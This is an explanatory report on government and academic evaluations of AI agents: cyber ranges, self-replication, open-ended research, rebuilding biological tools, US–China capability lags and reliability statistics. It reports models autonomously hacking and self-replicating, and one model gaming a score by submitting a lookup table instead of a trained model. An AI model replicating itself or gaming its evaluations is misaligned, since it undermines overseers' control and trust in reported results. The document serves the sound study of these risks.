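Evidence from outside government suggests that the 2025 findings are out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models completed a full replication chain against deliberately vulnerable machines, and that the copies could repeat it. These were easy conditions, as they were when AISI's cyber ranges were first solved.

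Realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may stay scarce. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a model could replicate. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. If so, restrictions on safe testing would explain the weak evidence as much as the models' own limits would.

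### From running experiments to doing research

UK AISI also tests agents on simplified AI research and development tasks, because agents that could do this work might greatly speed up AI development. Its December 2025 report charts progress on these tasks but discusses them only briefly. In the 2024 joint tests, agents failed almost all their runs on AISI's machine-learning tasks.

Agents have since made fast progress on research tasks that software can score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational studies. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. Complete projects are still harder. On a 2026 benchmark of 97 whole scientific workflows, the best agents finished 20.

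*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2026 experiment that gave agents research questions no program could mark. Six of the researchers work at AISI. The questions came from two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and free use of the web to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result.

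The agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

Most of the faults were in judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments that could not properly test them. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no solution existed. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted one. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half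 of the $3,000 unspent.

In *Transect* (October 2026), Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues examined a run on the second question in more detail, using AISI's tool of the same name for analysing long transcripts. The tool uses a language model to label each of the agent's outputs by type of activity, and shows the labels and the tokens used on a timeline. They say the agent used Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Kirgis and colleagues say all their runs of this kind used Opus 4.8.

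Sub-agents, to which the main agent had delegated work, generated 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. The run began with a long period of operational work, such as getting permissions and finding out which tools were available. In a separate count of 14.5 million tokens, about three quarters went to writing and reviewing the paper, and about 22,000, or 0.15%, went to thinking up possible solutions. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting".

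These counts fit the finding that the agent soon stopped looking for new ideas, but they are uncertain. Each output could have only one label, so an idea that came up while the agent was interpreting an experiment might be counted under a different label. The labelling model assigned the same label in all five passes for 82% of the outputs, so it was fairly consistent, but checking its accuracy would require comparing its labels with those of human experts. The low count might also reflect a scaffold that gave the agent little support for scientific work.

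The transcript also shows that human operators sent the agent 57 messages, mostly about permissions and access. The operators did not direct the research, but without their help the agent might have remained stuck on an administrative obstacle. Pilditch and colleagues could confirm only 20 of the 46 references in the agent's paper in scholarly databases, compared with 60 of 69 in the human paper. A missing match does not prove that the agent invented the reference.

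Two main runs are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and most of the same faults appeared, which makes it less likely that a single model or scaffold caused them.

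GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at research does not show how the newest models would do. Sol also failed at the cyber range Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it, and the research result could become out of date just as quickly.

### Rebuilding biological AI tools

In one of its 2025 tests, UK AISI gave agents a biological design task that involved finding parts in online databases and assembling them. The agents could retrieve the parts even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete the design because of errors such as joining the parts in the wrong order.

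*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could complete a larger task, rebuilding specialised AI tools that biologists use to design molecules and proteins. Some developers keep such tools private for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse, and an agent that could rebuild them from a published description would weaken that protection. AISI ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

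Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to design, program and train its own version. The researchers scored one function of the new tool as a percentage of the original's score. The table shows the average of three attempts by agents that had the full paper:

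| Original tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least complex | 101% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 110% | 91% | 92% | 77% |
| Most complex | 23% | 100%, but not a working tool | 0% | 18% |

On the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by submitting a lookup table of known structures instead of a trained model. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but its designs almost entirely lacked a structural feature common in the original tool's output. The researchers did not count any attempt at this tool as a clear success.

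The time limit may explain part of that failure. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original developers' training code for the same 12 hours on the same type of processor, it also scored 0%. They had not adapted the code to the shorter time, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher. Until someone repeats the test with more computing time, it will be hard to tell whether the agents lacked the skill or the time.

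For the intermediate tool, the developers' code reached 89% under the same limits, less than the code Claude Opus 5 wrote. This does not show that the agent's version is the better tool, because the agents optimised for the one function the researchers scored.

Some of the answers may also have come from the models' training data. The paper and code for the intermediate tool had been public since 2022, and an automatic check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts at it. The check flagged only 3 of 24 attempts at the least complex tool, whose code has never been public, so recall is less likely to explain the success there.

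Agents needed little information. Giving them the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average for the intermediate tool from 84.5% to 92.2% and made almost no difference for the least complex one. The average attempt cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool. Keeping the code private therefore does little to protect simple tools if the person rebuilding them can get suitable training data.

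### Do the 2026 results still fit the pattern?

In each of these fields, as on the cyber ranges, agents could do individual steps before they could complete the whole chain. This is partly unavoidable, because an agent can't finish a job while it still fails at a necessary step. The tests are more informative about how long the delay lasts.

In cyber security, an agent first solved a whole cyber range about a year after one first completed an expert-level task. In self-replication, agents completed the full chain against vulnerable machines slightly less than a year after the 60% scores on separate skills. This second comparison is less exact because different researchers ran the two tests under different conditions. AISI has not published a later result for the biological design task.

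By late 2026, agents could complete some long chains of work. All four agents rebuilt the least complex biological tool, which meant preparing data, designing a model, writing the code and training the model. GPT-6 Astra's solutions of Zero Energy are another example. In both cases, software could check whether the agent had reached the goal, and in the rebuilding test the agents could also measure their own progress.

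Open-ended research has no such measure, which may be why the research agents could do every technical step and still fail. But a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the agents received AI reviews that identified many of the faults human graders later found. The agents did not recognise which criticisms mattered most or respond with a better idea.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If those agents still write thorough papers about weak ideas, better engineering skills are not enough to close the gap in research.

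## What do the US government's evaluations add?

AISI's published work mainly tracks how much the strongest models can do. CAISI's public evaluations instead compare named models, usually a Chinese open-weight model with American closed ones, and several express the difference in months. These figures give security teams a rough idea of how soon anyone will be able to download a model with abilities that only a few companies offer today.

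CAISI focuses on Chinese models because the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of the leading ones, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains. American models appear mostly for comparison, but their scores are useful too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos Preview does better depends on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66% on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, but Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, which scores how far an agent gets towards a working attack on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

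### From test scores to months

Raw scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 40% on a hard one may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. CAISI gets around this with item response theory, the examiners' way of working out difficulty from the answers, with AI models as the candidates and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

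where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

This method needs no human timings, so it avoids the errors in METR's and AISI's task lengths. But an ability score can't be converted into hours of expert work, and, unlike a time horizon, it can change whenever CAISI adds another model.

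CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) rated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It draws one straight line through the American models that set a national record when they came out, starting with o1, and another through the Chinese record-setters. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now reached. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI found that American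 models generally led by about that much.

The same figures show that American models were improving fast. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, so the 460-point gap between them roughly equals eight months of progress, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap only partly reflects performance as agents, because the May estimate gave equal weight to security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and only the first two used agent tasks.

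The tests have equal weight, but those that models still fail affect the overall score more. Every model in the May comparison scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests. In this method, a task that a model solves 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information about its ability as one it solves half the time. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but finished 199 points behind it overall because it did worse on security, software and abstract reasoning.

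### Five Chinese models in ten months

The table gives each Chinese model's score on one security test and one software test, with the best American score from the same comparison in brackets. The exception is Kimi K3, whose bracketed figure is the average of several leading American models, as reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Model and date of report | Security test | Software test | Lag |
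|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | Cybench: 40% (74%) | SWE-bench Verified: 55% (67%) | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench: 40% (74%) | SWE-bench Verified: 56% (67%) | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CTF-Archive: 32% (71%) | PortBench: 44% (78%) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CTF-Archive: 39% (71%) | PortBench: 42% (80%) | About 6 months overall, 4 in security |
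| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench: 32% (76%) | Not tested | Not given |

CAISI moved to harder tests in 2026, so the drop from 40% to 32% does not mean that Chinese models got worse.

In 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by more as agents than at answering questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and slightly higher on one mathematics test. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 33 points below GPT-5 and no higher than DeepSeek V3.1, although it beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 14 points on another security test, CVE-Bench.

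GLM-5.2's shorter lag may partly reflect a change of tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but CAISI did not include ARC-AGI-2 in the 15 benchmarks it used for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, where an agent must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

Whether Chinese models are cheaper depends on which American model they are compared with. In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on security tasks that both always solved, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The tasks explain some of the difference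 between AISI's result and CAISI's, but CAISI had also excluded American models with much higher prices per token.

### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the test's most severe outcome, full control over what the targeted program runs, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A CAISI report earlier that month had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points should not count for much.

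On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

These runs could support two different estimates of how far K3 lags. K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But Opus 4.6 never finished the range, and the first model that did, Mythos Preview, was only about three months older than K3. The institutes did not give the lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall security ability on ExploitBench alone.

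### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that, according to CAISI, the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. Two months later, AISI reported that open-weight models were catching up in cyber security. They trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Much of this conflict comes from the choice of model. The May report covered V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 did not come out until June. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it found the model's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI used different tasks and also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 at all four of its skill levels, so the two institutes agree on the one model and subject they both measured.

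The measured lag also depends on the type of task. AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on self-contained security tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind across five subjects. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model in security even when new. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind there, compared with four on the self-contained tasks. Open-weight models therefore seem to be further behind on long chains of work than on separate tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it cannot tell whether the models lacked a security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

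CAISI also uses held-out tests, which developers cannot see in advance. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 16 points behind on the private PortBench. Training on public tests, or on similar tasks, would produce this pattern. But PortBench may be harder, and V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. Private tests also cannot explain why AISI found a shorter lag than CAISI did, since many of AISI's security tasks are private too.

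CAISI and AISI count tokens differently, which makes their budgets hard to compare. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens per task on CTF-Archive and PortBench. Tokens the agent writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens it reads, including repeats, count for another 2%. An agent might write 100,000 tokens and read 200,000 different ones, but reread its record so often that its total input reaches 10 million. CAISI would count 346,000 tokens, well within its limit. A plain count would be 10.1 million, about four times AISI's usual limit. Budgets probably had little effect on AISI's estimate of the lag, because its matches between open and closed models stayed the same when it allowed 50 million tokens per task.

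### How much ability is a month worth?

A lag in months measures time, and the difference in ability it stands for depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If their time horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

leading horizon / trailing horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The table applies this to the ends of AISI's old and new ranges. Eight and 4.7 months are AISI's two published doubling times, and three months is a hypothetical faster rate.

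| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 10 times |

If the leading models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months throughout, open-weight models narrowed the gap. The leading horizon was 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as theirs before, and is now 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the leading models have since sped up to a doubling every three months, the new ratio is 2.5 to 5, and the difference in ability is at least as large as before despite the shorter lag.

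A lag also describes only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, which predates the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

Evidence from the next major open-weight release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, was mixed. CAISI assessed it in September and called it the most capable open-weight model in cyber security, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The official estimate of its lag is around four months, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI used a different index of security benchmarks and got six to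 seven months. A four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the April models that made the jump, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with the models before the jump.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that how it compares with other models again depends on the length of the task. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. The Straits Times reports that in Irregular's tests of longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

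Chinese models' lag behind American ones may grow again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) suggested that it could reach nine months. Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips, and American companies are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs.

These estimates also matter to the debate about slowing AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

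### Disputes over the models and tests

DeepSeek estimated a shorter lag for V4 than CAISI did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company's technical paper put the model three to six months behind the frontier. In response to the possible objection that it picked tests on which V4 Pro did badly, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that it was running the model correctly. These steps rule out some kinds of bias, but other benchmarks might still have given a different lag.

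How the institutes prepare the models could also favour one side. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for its capability tests to reduce refusals. GLM-5.2 never refused a task in a separate check on ExploitBench. Ordinary customers can't buy the American models without these safeguards, so the security gap between the models the public can use may be smaller than the measured one. AISI says that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of open-weight models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

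The American reports also have a political context. According to NIST, when the first one came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented it as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The report found a large American lead in security and software, but the only Chinese models it covered were three from one company.

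Critics in Washington have complained more about what CAISI doesn't publish. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. The letter also objected that CAISI had lost two directors since April and no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, called American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official wrote that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat at the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

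## What does a success rate say about reliability on longer tasks?

Most scores that AISI and CAISI publish are averages over many tasks and runs. An average is enough to rank models, but someone who plans to leave an agent to do a job unsupervised needs to know how often it will finish that particular job, and how much the odds fall if the job is ten times longer than the test tasks.

### Four meanings of "80% reliable"

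The phrase "80% reliable" can mean any of the following:

1. Over many different tasks, 80% of the agent's runs succeed.
2. On one particular task, the agent succeeds in 80% of its runs.
3. On 80% of tasks, the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. This is Pass@k, which the joint tests of 2024 reported with k = 10.
4. On 80% of tasks, the agent succeeds in all k attempts. Researchers write this as pass^k.

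The table compares two imaginary agents on ten tasks. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Chance on one particular task | 80% on each | 100% on eight tasks, 0% on two |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.97% | 80% |
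| Success in all five attempts | 33% | 80% |

Agent A is more useful if someone can check its work and try again, while Agent B is more useful if someone can find out which eight tasks it handles and give the other two to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks close to its two-hour time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore raise its score on these tasks only from about a half to two thirds, or slightly higher, since METR runs each task six times and GPT-5 might eventually solve a few that it failed every time. If every one of many runs had to succeed, its score would fall to about a third.

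Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct answer. METR cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. When no program could check the answers, the usual ways of choosing among them stopped giving better results after several hundred attempts.

Each attempt must also be allowed enough tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little between successful runs, so attempts limited to far fewer tokens will probably all fail.

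### How errors add up

Small chances of failure compound over a long job, as they do on the 32-step cyber range. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 independent steps has a 36% chance of finishing the job (0.95^20). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 60%. If it repairs four out of five, the chance rises to 82%.

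In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a simple model of METR's results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive material decays:

P(t) = 0.5^(t / h50)

Here t is the human time for the task and h50 is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would therefore have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

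The model also gives the horizon at any success rate p as h50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5), where h50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks is 16 minutes, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of 43 seconds.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But he had not yet compared the two curves with a formal statistical test.

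METR's human testers did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the correct value for six hours.) People may be better than AI agents at repairing their mistakes, but Ord noted that the pattern could also come from combining testers of different ability.

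Combining easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would succeed on 74% of ten-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply 17% success on one-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 47%, because almost all of its successes would come from the easier tasks. A failure rate that seems to fall during a task therefore doesn't prove that the agent repairs its mistakes.

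### A failure rate that falls

Ord revised the model in February 2026, after another researcher's analysis of METR's data convinced him that the failure rate is not constant. The new version adds a second number, k:

P(t) = 0.5^((t / h50)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has completed the first part is less likely to fail in the next. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

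The next table compares the predictions of different curves that all pass through AISI's figure of 80% at 16 minutes. The last row uses the logistic curve that METR and AISI fit, with an assumed slope of 1.

| Assumed curve | 99% horizon | 50% horizon | Predicted success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 43 seconds | 50 minutes | 4% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 5 seconds | 106 minutes | 32% |
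| Logistic, slope 1 | 39 seconds | 64 minutes | 21% |

With a falling rate, agents would do better on long tasks but would be less likely to achieve near-perfect results on short ones. The data cannot settle which curve is right. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because he finds it more plausible on general grounds. He estimates that its 99% horizon is about 20 times shorter than the logistic curve's, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

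METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on such tasks. A few broken tasks could also change the result, because at 99% even one false failure in a hundred runs matters. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons.

The shape of the curve is weak evidence of whether agents have become better at repairing mistakes. Ord reports that k has changed little as models have improved, while the failure rate has dropped at every stage of a task. Transcripts give more direct evidence. Agents often failed to correct early mistakes on long tasks in AISI's first tests, in 2024, but in the Zero Energy range in 2026, agents tested their own hypotheses and repaired their own tools.

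The simple multiplication can also overestimate reliability, because a step may become harder when it is part of a longer job. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models failed on tasks when several appeared in the same prompt, even though they solved those tasks reliably alone. Models used fewer reasoning tokens per task as the number of tasks grew, and the tasks that normally needed the most reasoning were affected most. The tasks were independent, so the failures did not come from early mistakes carrying over into later work. An agent might similarly put too little effort into one hard step of a long job, although the experiment did not test agents on such jobs.

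### What ten runs can show

AISI usually runs about ten attempts at a cyber range, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The intervals in this table are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from the published counts, and do not come from AISI or CAISI.

| Result | True success rate could be |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, on The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
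| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, on The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The interval excludes any success rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. An agent with a 73.5% success rate would solve a range 12 times in a row with a probability of 0.735^12, or 2.5%, so 73.5% is the lower end of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval.

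Even that lower end implies few unrecoverable mistakes. The model's median run lasted 15.4 hours. If the failure rate per hour is constant, a 74% chance of lasting that long means a 2% chance of such a mistake in each hour.

More runs narrow the interval slowly. If a model solved a range in 30 of 100 runs, the interval would be 21% to 40%, about a third as wide as the interval for 3 of 10. Showing that an agent is at least 99% reliable on one task would take 368 runs without a failure. That many runs of Zero Energy would cost about $62,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run.

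The intervals hold only if the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. They don't cover performance on other networks or the effect of a flaw shared by every run. All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took place on a misconfigured network, so repeating them there would not show how the model would perform on a correctly configured one.

### AISI's statistical tools

When a test has many tasks, the usual mistake is to treat every run as separate evidence. AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks with five attempts each, or 350 runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of them. If all 350 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But if the model either always solves or always fails each task, the repeats add no information, and the margin for a wider population of similar tasks is about 9 points.

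*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for such data that uses hierarchical Bayesian models to estimate success rates for individual tasks, groups of tasks and the whole test together. If an agent succeeds in one of two runs on a task, a simple calculation gives a success rate of 50%. A hierarchical model also uses the agent's results on similar tasks, and gives them more weight when the task has few runs of its own. It gives a range of plausible values at each level.

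AISI needs methods that work with little data because solving a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the framework, reports that the framework worked well on GAIA, a public set of general-assistant tasks that models often solved every time or never. A version that allowed for extra variation in success rates between tasks fitted the results better than one that did not.

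A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignore the grouping of runs can make models appear to differ when they do not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results, but its estimates changed a lot with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much extra reasoning helped was only a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the bootstrap's.

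AISI's second tool, optstop, is the early-stopping program mentioned earlier. According to AISI, it stops a test when the range of plausible values is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs in nine trial settings without changing the overall conclusions. A representative test had 200 items with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 runs. Removing 97% of them would leave 60 runs, so at least 140 items would get no attempt. That may be enough to estimate an average, but not to tell which tasks an agent handles reliably. The trials also used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and writing, with many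 repeats. A test of long agent runs that starts with only five attempts per task has fewer that can be removed.

### Are newer models more reliable?

AISI's evidence suggests that newer models are more reliable. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, which excludes most lucky successes. They then measured reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded. Newer models had more tasks within reach and were more reliable on them, except on HealthBench, where reliability did not improve. On the cyber, mathematics and command-line tasks, reliability improved most on the harder tasks.

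In a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain in customer service and a barely visible one on GAIA.

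The two studies define reliability differently. For repeated attempts, Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a newer model goes from never solving a task to solving it 60% of the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. AISI would probably count this as greater reach. A model can therefore become more useful while becoming less consistent by the Princeton measure.

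The Princeton team's overall score also includes how much an agent's actions and costs vary, how well it copes with changes to the task, and how well it judges its own chances of success. Tool failures did little harm to most models, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A test that always uses the same wording would miss this weakness.

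AISI's method gives agents more help, because any correct submission counts and the scaffold often tells the agent whether its answer is right. AISI's results are good evidence that newer models find solutions more consistently when they can keep trying, but weaker evidence that a user can trust the first answer.

AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. In July 2026, it said the full analysis was still to come.

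Some of these declines may be due to chance. Suppose an older model solves a task 60% of the time and a newer model solves it 80% of the time. If each makes five attempts, the newer model will score lower about 14% of the time. If both solve the task 60% of the time, the newer model will score lower about 37% of the time. Chance declines are less likely on tasks that both models almost always or almost never solve.

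If many of the declines are real, some users could get worse results after an upgrade even though the average is higher. A company that relies on an agent for one task would need to test the new model on that task, preferably with many more than five runs.

### Which success rate matters?

The right success-rate threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. Someone who can recognise success and retry easily needs an average of 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate. Raising the rate from 40% to 45% reduces that average from 2.5 to 2.2, while raising it from 95% to 100% hardly changes it. The second improvement matters far more to someone who cannot check the work, because it removes an unnoticed failure in one task out of twenty. METR suggests measuring reliability in "nines" in such cases, so that going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going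 from 99% to 99.9%.

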